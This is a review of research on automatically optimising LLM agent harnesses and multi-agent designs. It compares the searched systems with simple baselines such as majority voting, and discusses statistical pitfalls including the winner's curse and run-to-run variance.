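In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) test fairly directly whether it helps to let an optimiser edit an agent's code as well as its prompts. Their framework saves each version in Git, limits how often an optimiser can evaluate its changes, and keeps the test data hidden. They compared eight optimiser set-ups on five tasks, with three runs each and eight evaluations per run. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

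The table gives average scores in per cent for the starting agent and four of the set-ups. "Retail" is customer service for a shop, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Optimiser | May change | GAIA | GPQA | MATH | Retail | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7 | 60 | 87 | 38 | 61 | 50 |
| GEPA | Text and settings | 21 | 58 | 86 | 38 | 66 | 54 |
| VeRO's agent, restricted | Text and settings | 11 | 60 | 88 | 42 | 69 | 54 |
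| Claude Code alone | All code | 13 | 58 | 88 | 43 | 65 | 53 |
| VeRO's agent | All code | 26 | 64 | 86 | 55 | 73 | 61 |

GEPA and the restricted version of VeRO's agent could change the same parts, and they ended with the same average. When VeRO's agent could edit all the code, it gained another seven points. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the GAIA agent started with no tools and most GAIA questions need them. Without GAIA, the full version still leads the restricted one by about five points, but it could also use sub-agents and a library of design patterns, which may account for part of the lead. Claude Code alone could also change everything, and it did no better than the methods that changed only text and settings.

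Ursekar and colleagues found that none of the optimisers helped much on MATH or GPQA, where scores stayed flat across budgets from 2 to 32 evaluations. The gains came on tasks where the agent has to find information or act through tools, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' explanation that a better design can't supply facts the model lacks.

The gains also depended on the starting agent. In a separate experiment on GAIA, the best gain was 11.5 points for a minimal agent and 6.9 for one that already had more tools and a much longer prompt. The Darwin Gödel Machine also began with a very simple agent, so its large gains are probably a poor guide to what a team with a well-built agent should expect.

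Although the optimisers could edit all the code, they mostly changed prompts. After the first round of changes, more than half of their attempts included a prompt edit, and their changes became less varied as the search went on. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the optimisers went back to prompts when more ambitious changes failed.

It is hard to name one kind of edit that reliably helps. On TerminalBench-2, two of three runs found the same bug in the code that reads tool calls, which had caused 11 of the starting agent's 41 crashes. One of those runs cut crashes and timeouts to 27 but passed 27 of the 89 tasks, the same number as the starting agent. The run that missed the bug passed 33, mainly by using fewer tokens. Each set-up ran only once, and the search and the final test used the same tasks.

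### How far the winner is from its parent

Permission to rewrite everything doesn't mean that the winning version is very different. Wei and colleagues describe a harness that their search selected after two rounds. It keeps the original prompts and the original loop, and changes only the method that runs each step, by adding four checks:

- When the agent is about to run out of steps or time, the harness tells it to submit its best attempt.
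- If the agent submits an empty patch, the harness asks it to make an edit and to include any new files.
- Before accepting the first real patch, the harness asks the agent to compare its function names and signatures with the repository's tests.
- If the final patch doesn't apply cleanly, the harness submits the sandbox's own record of the changes instead.

Three of these mainly keep an agent from losing work it has done or the chance to do more. Only the check against the repository's tests is meant to improve the fix itself. An experienced engineer might add safeguards like these after reading a few dozen failed runs.

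The proposer's instructions, though, required it to keep every method of the parent word for word and add exactly one new mechanism per candidate, so each candidate was almost certain to resemble its parent closely. This harness also comes from the variant with Opus 4.8 as proposer, and Wei and colleagues retrained Qwen between rounds, so the final score of 71.6% doesn't measure the effect of the four checks alone. In the variant where Qwen proposed its own changes, the final harness raised the score of the original, untrained Qwen from 61.0% to 64.5%.

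HarnessFlow had no such rule, but its winning SWE-bench agent still developed by adding features. Over four generations it gained a search through the repository's history, better compatibility with the Python interpreter, lookup of individual functions and classes, and a way to shrink large patches. The validation score rose from 67.6% to 79.2%, and the test score from 67.1% to 75.4%. The history search needs checking, because SWE-bench tasks are real bugs that someone later fixed, and the agent could find the fix if the repository still contained later commits.

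Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, examined a winning design that had moved further from its starting point. They used Meta-Harness to improve a text classifier on three datasets at once. The original harness put labelled examples in a prompt and returned the answer. The new one chooses among three prompts based on the number and average length of the possible labels. This suited the datasets in the search, one of which allows several labels per case. But on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with exactly one correct label each, the same rule selected the prompt that allows several. For a question about getting a card in the United States, the classifier returned both "order_physical_card" and "country_support", when only the second was correct.

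### Whether separate gains can be merged

Different versions often improve on different tasks, so combining them might be the next step. HarnessFlow gives every version a single parent, and Hong and colleagues leave merging branches to future work. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, Seyoum and Mittur (2026) report results for later versions that inherited mechanisms from earlier ones.

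The main study used 12 internal debugging tasks at the chip company NVIDIA. In each task, the agent had to find the function responsible for a failed test of a chip design. The agents used Kimi K3 and had five attempts per task.

| Harness | Solved at least once | Solved at least twice | Correct attempts | Finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
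| Evidence-grounded | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 20 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Batched causal | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 21 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The evidence-grounded harness included an instruction to search only for text the agent had already seen, and it limited how much the agent could read. The batched causal harness kept these rules and added instructions to trace a failure from its source to the place where it was detected, and to make several tool calls at once. It solved a task that neither earlier harness could, but failed one that the evidence-grounded version had solved. Together the two evolved versions solved 11 tasks. The later version's prompt was 47% longer, at about 42,000 characters, which may have made the rules harder to follow.

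The main improvement was that the evolved agents finished more of their attempts. Half of the original agent's finished attempts were correct, compared with about a third for each evolved version, so most of the additional answers were wrong. The search had also used all 12 tasks, which should have made good results easier to get.

In a larger search, Seyoum and Mittur tested 958 versions. By iteration 8, the search had kept a version that solved three tasks, and no other version replaced it in the next 91 iterations. Yet the versions in the archive together solved ten tasks. Seyoum and Mittur read this as a failure to combine specialised abilities. But there may have been fewer such abilities to combine, because testing 958 versions meant at least 958 attempts at each task, and one unchanged agent might also solve several more tasks with that many attempts. A strict rule for replacing the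 current version can also reject a better one because of a single unlucky failure.

### New tasks, or the same tasks more often

To tell these explanations apart, researchers can use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

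The term after the minus sign is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ all failed. Suppose two trip planners each make eight attempts at two requests.

| | Lisbon trip | Rail journey | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 79% |
| New planner | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 50% |

The new planner is twice as likely to succeed in one attempt, but it can no longer plan the rail journey. For a traveller who wants one plan, pass@1 is what matters. Results for larger $k$ matter when something can pick out a correct attempt, such as tests for a program, or when a later search or training run will learn from the successes.

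Kim and colleagues call an improvement "elicitation" if the agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve, and "expansion" if it solves new ones. They ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, then gave the original and improved agents up to 64 or 128 attempts per task. They also ran the original harness with a larger model or more reasoning.

On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges that fit a case, the new harness mostly elicited ability that GPT-OSS-20B already had. It raised the model's pass@1 by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from tasks the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old harness. Of the 100 tasks, the model solved seven that it had never solved with the old harness, but no longer solved four others. With one attempt, GPT-OSS-20B on the new harness beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the old one by 16 points, but with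 64 attempts the larger model solved 60 tasks and the smaller one 56.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the new harness at high $k$. The models ran at temperature zero. The old harness drew a fresh set of examples for each attempt, while the new one rebuilt its memory from the same pool. If the fresh examples made the old harness's answers more varied, the old harness would gain more from repeated attempts without being better at the task.

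On the hard questions in HotpotQA, the improved agents solved 71% to 73% within 128 attempts, compared with 71% for the original Qwen3-8B agent and 78% for Qwen3-32B. The differences are small, since these percentages correspond to 29 or 30 of the 41 questions for the improved agents, 29 for the original and 32 for Qwen3-32B. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions. The new harness's pass@1 on hard questions was 59.3%, almost the same as Qwen3-32B's 59.5%, but it still solved only 73% of them within 128 attempts.

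AppWorld provides the strongest evidence that revising an agent expands the set of tasks it can solve. The original agent solved 83% of the hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the revised agents solved 89% to 92% with the same model and reasoning setting. The best revised agent matched the original agent run at a higher reasoning setting.

Revising a harness can let the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before, if the revision changes what information the model gets. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the needed page in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

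## Whether searched systems beat simple baselines at equal cost

Most searched systems call the model more often than the systems they replace, so the extra calls may explain their gains. A developer can use CoT-SC to add calls without any search.

Voting helps when the right answer is also the model's most common answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 32% of the time. Still, the sceptics reasonably demand that a searched system that costs as much as five answers should beat a vote among five answers rather than a single answer. The early ARC result for Meta Agent Search doesn't meet this standard, because its best agent could make far more calls than CoT-SC.

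### Designing agents without looking at earlier ones

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, Batu El, Mert Yuksekgonul and James Zou tested whether Meta Agent Search learns from its archive. They kept the original models and the 30 iterations per search, started from seven hand-made agents, and varied only which agents the meta agent could read before writing the next one. The table gives test scores averaged over three runs.

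| What the meta agent reads | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, best hand-made agent | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| Every earlier agent, as in the original method | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-made agents | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

A meta agent that reads only the seven hand-made agents makes 30 separate attempts at the same job. It beat the original method by 3.7 points on average. The evolutionary version, which selects the best earlier agents for the meta agent to read, did no better on the test questions.

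Nearly three quarters of that 3.7-point gap comes from MGSM. Without MGSM, the averages are 57.2 and 55.9. The MGSM scores also varied between runs, by about 5 points for the original method and 8 for the separate attempts, if the published spreads are standard deviations. These results are therefore good evidence that the archive didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. All three searches still beat the best hand-made agent on average.

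The archive in these tests held code and scores. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes a case where a different kind of memory did help, a log of earlier edits and their outcomes. Without it, the meta agent kept rediscovering similar fixes. A short list of what has already failed may be more useful to a model than 30 complete programs, most of them mediocre. But the same paper recommends several independent searches rather than one long search at the same budget, which fits the result above.

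The chosen agents scored higher on the questions used to select them than on the test. In the evolutionary version, the chosen MMLU agent scored 76.6 on the selection questions and 65.8 on the test. Luck can't explain the whole gap, although the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Between selection and test, scores in all three searches fell by at least 8 points on MMLU but very little on DROP, so the MMLU selection questions were probably easier as well.

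If the designs had different strengths, a team could keep several and send each question to the one that suits it. El and colleagues found that the agents mostly succeeded on the same questions, especially in the evolutionary version. They measured this by cosine similarity, which for right-or-wrong scores is the number of questions both agents get right, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each gets right. This measure tends to be higher for more accurate agents, even if their successes are unrelated. Two unrelated agents that each get 60 of 100 questions right will share about 36 correct answers, a similarity of 0.6, while two that each get 90 right will have a similarity of about 0.9. El and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a second measure showed similar trends.

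For each version, the 90 agents from its three runs together solved 94% to 96% of the selection questions on average, counting a question as solved if any agent got it right. This is weak evidence that choosing the right agent would help much, because 90 guesses per question would include the right answer to nearly every multiple-choice question. Even on MGSM, where guessing rarely works, 90 attempts by a single agent might solve almost as many.

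### Random search as a baseline

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave the meta agent even less information. They had it write 50 independent agents for AIME problems and kept the one with the best validation score. They compared this agent with the results of Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search over programs that tested about 60 agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano.

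Based on ten test runs of each chosen agent, a run of ShinkaEvolve's agent had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the randomly sampled one. A hand-written majority vote, which takes only a few lines of code, beat both, as well as Meta Agent Search. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising samples before choosing, random sampling did find an agent about as good as a vote over ten answers.

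Researchers in neural architecture search had the same argument in 2019. In experiments by Li and Talwalkar, random search kept up with ENAS, with an error of 2.85% on an image benchmark against the published 2.89% for ENAS. Another method, DARTS, was still better than random search with about the same amount of compute. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers from major conferences and could not exactly reproduce the search in any of them. Most of these papers reported only the best network found, apparently from a single search.

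The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that random search does well when experts have filled the search space with good options, and poorly in some large spaces. A more sophisticated search has little to add when any design in the best tenth is good enough, because thirty random tries have a 96% chance of including one. That chance falls to 26% if the design must be in the best hundredth.

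A language model's samples aren't random in that sense. GPT-4o mostly wrote variations on published agents, so 30 of its programs are more like 30 draws from a small space of designs that experts have already explored. Random search also does well because results often depend on only a few settings, according to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026). For question-answering agents, one such setting may be how many answers the agent collects before it decides, and almost any batch of 30 designs will include a few that collect several.

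The 2023 survey also describes local search, which moves from one network to a similar one, as a strong baseline in both small and large search spaces. Local search is the closest equivalent in this older field to making local edits to an agent.

### When a search pays for itself

Even a search that finds a better agent may not be worth its cost. El and colleagues ask how many tasks a searched agent must handle before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of designing it, falls below that of a hand-designed agent.

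Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $c$ the cost of running the new agent on one task, and $p$ its accuracy. The old agent costs $c_0$ per task and has accuracy $p_0$. After $n$ tasks, the new agent has cost $C_0 + nc$ and given about $np$ correct answers. The old agent pays $c_0/p_0$ for each correct answer. The two are level when

$$\frac{C_0 + nc}{np} = \frac{c_0}{p_0}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $np$ and solving for $n$ gives

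$$n = \frac{C_0}{p\,c_0/p_0 - c}.$$

The denominator is the saving per task. The term $p\,c_0/p_0$ is the cost of getting the new agent's correct answers from the old agent, and $c$ is the new agent's cost. The search can pay for itself only if the saving is positive, which requires accuracy to rise by a larger proportion than running cost.

Suppose the old trip planner costs 5 cents per request and gets half of them right, so each acceptable plan costs 10 cents. A $300 search finds a planner that costs 6 cents per request and gets 70% right. At the old cost per acceptable plan, getting 70% right would cost 7 cents per request. The new planner therefore saves $0.07 - 0.06 = 0.01$ dollars per request, and the search pays for itself after 30,000 requests. If the new planner costs 8 cents at the same accuracy, the saving is $0.07 - 0.08 = -0.01$ dollars. Each acceptable plan then costs 11.4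 cents, excluding the search, so the search never pays for itself.

In the experiments, only one of the three versions of the search ever broke even. It was the version that ignored earlier designs, and it did so only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions. On average, the designed agents cost more to run than the hand-made ones, and those from the original method cost the most. MGSM had the largest gain in accuracy, from 38.4 to 51.8, but the search never broke even there. If those test averages are the right inputs to the formula, the new agent must have cost at least a third more per question.

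This criterion ignores the consequences of a wrong answer. It would favour a planner that costs half a cent per plan but gives nine travellers in ten a bad one, because each acceptable plan costs only 5 cents. El and colleagues note that their analysis suits tasks with a strong verifier, where someone can throw away the bad answers and try again.

If each bad plan costs the company $1 in complaints, the 8-cent planner becomes the cheaper option. It costs 3 cents more per request than the old one but prevents a bad plan in one request out of five, which saves an average of 20 cents per request. At a net saving of 17 cents per request, the company recovers the $300 cost of the search after about 1,800 requests. When mistakes are expensive, accuracy at a given cost matters more than cost per correct answer.

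### Six automatic methods against five answers and a vote

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of the sceptics' claim. It compares CoT-SC, with five answers per question, against six methods that build or choose a multi-agent system automatically, using four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the researchers had helped build two of the six methods, MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra, so they had no obvious reason to want the methods to fail.

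DyLAN picks the most useful agents from a small team with different roles. MAS-Zero designs a new system for every question. MAS-Orchestra uses a trained model to pass each question to sub-agents, such as one that runs a debate. The other three are AFlow, MaAS and Meta Agent Search.

The table shows accuracy in per cent using GPT-5, with the cost in brackets. HLE-Maths is the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. BrowseComp-Plus questions require repeated searches through a fixed collection of documents.

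| Method | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT, one answer | 87.1 ($7) | 29.9 ($34) | 43.9 ($15) | 83.3 ($13) |
| CoT-SC, five answers | 87.4 ($46) | 33.9 ($116) | 57.1 ($286) | 83.9 ($67) |
| DyLAN | 82.3 ($38) | 35.5 ($115) | 56.0 ($227) | 76.2 ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 ($637) | 38.2 ($1,288) | 45.5 ($998) | 71.6 ($1,370) |
| AFlow | 84.1 ($275) | 32.7 ($785) | 39.1 ($998) | 75.8 ($190) |
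| MaAS | 87.0 ($39) | 35.3 ($221) | 32.7 ($95) | 81.6 ($126) |
| Meta Agent Search | 85.2 ($832) | 34.6 ($847) | 27.2 ($125) | 67.6 ($650) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 ($42) | 37.6 ($147) | 41.8 ($84) | 77.9 ($87) |

On three of the four benchmarks, none of the six beat CoT-SC. Some trailed it by wide margins. Meta Agent Search was 30 points behind on software repairs and 16 points behind on document search.

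HLE-Maths was the exception. With GPT-5, five of the six systems did better than CoT-SC on it. DyLAN's 1.6-point lead, at the same cost, amounts to fewer than three of the 168 questions. MAS-Orchestra led by 3.7 points but cost about a quarter more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS answered 58 questions correctly and CoT-SC answered 44 at nearly equal cost, though this was a single run. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a complicated system helps only when the model is strong enough to use it.

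Their own table doesn't quite support their claim that automatic systems "consistently underperform" CoT-SC. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat CoT-SC by about four points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less both times. With GPT-5, CoT-SC's four extra answers added less than a point on GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, and multiplied the cost by five or six.

Other details of the comparison favour the baseline. For CoT and CoT-SC, the table reports the best score observed across the different set-ups. The costs include the search, spread over at most 268 test questions, so a team with 100,000 questions would pay far less per question for a design that it finds once. MAS-Zero wouldn't benefit, because it searches again for each question. Jwalapuram and colleagues also shortened Meta Agent Search from 30 iterations to as few as five on some benchmarks with GPT-5, to save money.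 However, most of these systems were also less accurate than the baseline, and spreading the search cost over more questions wouldn't change that.

### What the generated systems were doing

The team also found that much of the structure inside the systems did very little. DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they usually had nothing to discuss. Giving every agent the same generic role worked about as well as giving them expert roles (54.4% against 53.4%). In MAS-Zero, the verifier picked designs from the later search rounds less than 15% of the time, although the user had paid for all of them.

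AFlow produced 14 final workflows across the datasets and models. Seven of them ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is CoT-SC with fewer samples. Four of those seven scored below CoT-SC.

A search over programs may not always end up with a vote. In these tests, AFlow's ready-made operators were a direct answer, a step-by-step answer and a way of combining answers, which made a vote the obvious thing to build. The search also had only 32 validation questions per benchmark, so it could hardly have detected the benefit of anything subtler. But the result does weaken claims of discovery, because a person who wanted three answers and a vote could have written that workflow without the search.

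### The finance task and the expert's design

Ordinary benchmarks may not need several agents, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that should need them. Each problem has 30 days of prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. For each investor, the system has to find the dates on which one more trade would have met a profit target. It then has to name the investor with the earliest or latest such date. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another, so the work can be split among agents.

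The team also designed a system for it by hand:

1. **Read the problem.** One model call extracts the investors' names, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner.
2. **Find the facts.** For each investor, an extractor agent picks out the relevant trades and prices from the long tables.
3. **Calculate.** A calculator agent gets only those extracts, and works out the profit so far and the price needed.
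4. **Compare.** Ordinary Python code runs the investors in parallel and picks the winner.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-SC | 22.1 | 26.1 | 57.0 |
| AFlow | 19.8 | 20.3 | 56.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 14.8 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| Expert's design | 22.6 | 36.1 | 96.5 |

With GPT-5, the expert's design raised accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5% and cost $555, compared with $478 for CoT-SC. The best automatic method, MAS-Orchestra, gained six points at nearly twice the cost of CoT-SC. The expert's design barely helped GPT-4o, which still made mistakes when finding prices and doing calculations.

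This result is encouraging for supporters of searching over structures. A gain of nearly 40 points at about the same cost can't come from extra computation. It shows that a good structure exists for this task, one far better than taking a vote among five answers. Meta Agent Search can write any Python function, so its search space included designs like the expert's.

None of the tested searches found anything close to this result, so it is much less encouraging for anyone thinking of paying for a search today. Meta Agent Search ended at 20.2% with GPT-5, far below the 48.5% from a single chain-of-thought answer. Since the method normally starts with chain of thought in its archive, either the 16 validation problems were a very poor guide for choosing a design or something in the set-up went wrong.

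Both readings seem right. But the expert had a big advantage, since the same team wrote the task and knew exactly which steps solve it. A fairer comparison would give the searches the same written description of those steps. The test also left out methods such as Meta-Harness and HarnessFlow, where a coding agent reads full records of failed runs. If that agent read a record of GPT-5 losing track of one investor's trades among 30 days of prices, it might well split the work by investor.

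This task also shows the weakness of judging by cost per correct answer. Answering each question once with chain-of-thought cost $147 over the whole test, and about half as much per correct answer as the expert's design. By the break-even formula, the expert's design would never pay for itself compared with this baseline, even if the expert worked for free. But the baseline was wrong half the time, which few people would accept from a financial assistant.

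### Tasks where repeated answers don't help

Majority voting is hard to apply to SWE-bench Verified because two correct patches may look nothing alike. In the EvoMAS tests by Hu and colleagues, a single software agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33.6% of issues with 2.3 million tokens. A majority vote used 11.7 million tokens and resolved only 30.3%. Running the agent in a loop used 29 million, more than 12 times as many as the single agent, and still resolved 33.6%. EvoMAS resolved more issues than the loop while using no more tokens, so computation alone can't easily explain its gain.

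Jwalapuram and colleagues found the opposite for voting on software repairs, with CoT-SC beating a single GPT-5 answer by 13 points on SWE-Bench Lite. CoT-SC used only five answers but reportedly cost nineteen times as much as the single answer, so the two scores may come from quite different set-ups.

In data analysis, too, one answer often isn't enough. In *ST-Bench*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five methods that generate multi-agent systems on 100 tasks from published Earth science, such as forecasting river flow and predicting crop yields. Training each method in two ways gave ten configurations, all running on GPT-5. Nine of the ten beat the cheapest single-agent baseline, and the best scored almost three times as high. The best configuration took about four times as long to run as the baseline, but another got most of the benefit in less than twice the baseline's time.

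Most of that gain came from producing usable results more often. A query counted only if the system reported valid numbers, with at least one above zero and no placeholder value. When the single agent produced such numbers, they were about as good as those of the generated systems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the benefit is conditional. A useful further test would be to give the single agent one added rule, to try again whenever the output is missing or obviously a placeholder. This local edit would take only a few lines and might close much of the gap.

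### A terminal instead of a toolset

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for simple agents in office software. The study tested three agents, each run with the same models, on 729 tasks such as creating records and ordering equipment, across three business platforms. One agent had ready-made tools, one used a web browser, and one had only a terminal and a file system, from which it could write code and call the platform directly. The table gives the success rate and the cost per task.

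| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The terminal cost much less than the browser with all four models. It did about as well with three of them and better with Gemini. The ready-made tools failed mostly because they didn't cover what the tasks required. On ServiceNow, one of the platforms, 83 narrow tools gave success rates of 12% to 19%. A single general tool that could make any API call closed nearly the whole gap with the terminal, so flexible access matters more than the terminal itself.

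The tools came from free public packages, and better ones would have improved the results. Bechard and colleagues also describe their tasks as simple, with most needing only a few calls. People built all three agents, so the study doesn't test how well a search works. It does suggest that a search should start from an agent with a terminal. Such an agent can already do most of what added tools would allow, so the search has fewer easy gains left to find.

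The agent also improved when it could save notes on what it had learned for later tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, its success rate rose by 3.4 points and its cost per task fell by 44%. These gains came without any redesign, and the notes are short files that a person can read.

### Comparisons that test the size of the change

Most of this evidence concerns whether many agents beat one. Tran and Kiela test only this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens, and the single agent did at least as well unless it had trouble using its context. The CoT-SC comparisons and ST-Bench address the same question. These results don't favour either way of searching, because both whole-design search and local edits can produce a single agent or a team.

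El and colleagues compared whole-design searches with one another. They found that reading old designs added little, but they didn't test whether editing an old design would have worked better.

Jwalapuram and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between Meta Agent Search, which writes a new program each time, and AFlow, which usually revises an earlier one. Excluding Gemini, both were tested on 14 combinations of model and task. AFlow scored higher in nine, Meta Agent Search in four, and they tied in one. AFlow's biggest leads came on long or complicated tasks, where a newly written program can fail in more ways. But the budgets weren't equal, since AFlow had 20 rounds and tested each workflow five times, while Meta Agent Search often had fewer rounds.

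Gideoni and colleagues compared methods on ten hard optimisation problems, allowing each method to write 50 programs. Writing the 50 programs independently beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the problems. One of their explanations is that ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a file instead of rewriting it, which makes slow progress when there are few tries. In another experiment, they restated a maths problem so that the search covered a larger class of solutions. All three methods they tested had stopped at 0.3521 on the original version and reached 0.3482 on the new one (lower is better), so the range of solutions searched mattered more there than the search method.

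Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *ADIAS*. They compared a method that edits only a written skill document, one that edits predetermined components, and Meta-Harness, which can change the whole program. Each had ten rounds of 15 training episodes, and the same model served as designer and agent. Their own method, ADIAS, can also change any of the code, but at most three components per revision. It keeps a list of recurring failures and what earlier versions tried against each one, and uses this list to decide what to fix next.

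On five interactive benchmarks, ADIAS beat the strongest competitor by 25.2% on average. This result favours small, targeted edits to a program when any part of it can be changed. Removing ADIAS's list of unresolved problems, or the planning based on it, lowered performance by up to 40.7%, so much of the advantage may come from tracking those problems rather than from limiting edits to three components. Jiang and colleagues also matched the number of rounds and episodes but not the tokens each designer used.

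*Agent-UCT* (2026) describes a stricter way to match budgets. It compares three search methods, including AFlow, over the same 61,344 possible workflows and counts every token, even those spent proposing and repairing designs. Across five random seeds and three spending limits, the best method varied with both the seed and the limit, so running each search only once could have produced a different winner.

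## How well tests predict the next version's behaviour

Before a team replaces a system with a new version, it wants to know whether the new version will score as well on new tasks as it did in testing, and whether it can still do what the old one could. A new version can do one without the other, as with the planner that did better on Lisbon trips but could no longer plan rail journeys.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

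Suppose a search produces 30 designs, each with a 50% chance of solving any given task, and scores every design on 100 validation tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The best of 30 such scores is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 60% in validation but will average 50% on new tasks. With 1,000 validation tasks, the winner scores about 53% in validation. With 20, the number Hu and colleagues used for ARC, it scores about 72%.

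This calculation assumes that the designs' errors are independent. In practice, all the candidates usually face the same tasks, some of which are easy for every design and some too hard for any. Suppose every design solves 40 of the 100 tasks, none solves another 40, and each has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 20. The average score is still 50%, but luck affects only those 20 tasks, and the best of 30 designs scores about 54.5%. Shared tasks can also make every score too high by the same amount, if the validation set is easier than later tasks, as El and colleagues' MMLU questions probably were. This error doesn't change which design wins, and comparing the candidates won't reveal it.

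Picking the winner by its test score can inflate that score only slightly. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this inflation in automated machine learning, which searches over conventional prediction models. It was 0.27 points at the largest budget, compared with a theoretical bound of 1.30, though part of that gap exists because the two figures measure slightly different things. The inflation grew with the number of candidates.

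Designs also differ in true quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that isn't. When the search measures gains on fresh tasks, the winner's measured gain is too high by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $\kappa_K$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $K$ candidates exceeds the average (about 2.04 for 30 candidates), and $h^2$ is the share of the measured variance that reflects real differences. In the first example $h^2$ is zero, which gives the full 10 points. If the designs' true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would exceed the average by about 14 points, and half of that lead would be real.

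The same effect occurs when a search tries many local edits. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing the best of several equally good prompts on one labelled dataset favours whichever prompt suited that sample. Versions edited from the same parent probably succeed on mostly the same tasks, which reduces the inflation, but the real differences between them are probably small too.

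Accepting edits one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an edit lowers the trip planner's accuracy by 5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points. The edit will appear to help about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average 2.6 points. A search that tries 50 such edits and keeps every apparent improvement will adopt about eight of them.

### How much two runs of the same search differ

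A fresh test set gives a fair score for the winning system, but it can't show what the same search would find if it were run again. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of this in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, running 1,030 separate searches with seven methods, including GEPA and Meta-Harness. They tested each resulting system several times, which let them separate the noise in testing one system from the differences between searches. The testing noise had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. The standard deviation in true quality between searches with identical settings ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

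Differences that large make it expensive to show that one method beats another. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation between searches, $\sigma$ is the testing noise and $\Delta$ is the true difference between two methods, each method needs about

$$N = 15.7 \times \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

searches for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a combined standard deviation of 4.1 points and a true difference of 3.4, that is 23 searches per method, which is Zeng and colleagues' figure for Terminal-Bench. They chose 3.4 points because it was the median lead over the strongest competitor in 171 published results. Only six of those results averaged more than one search.

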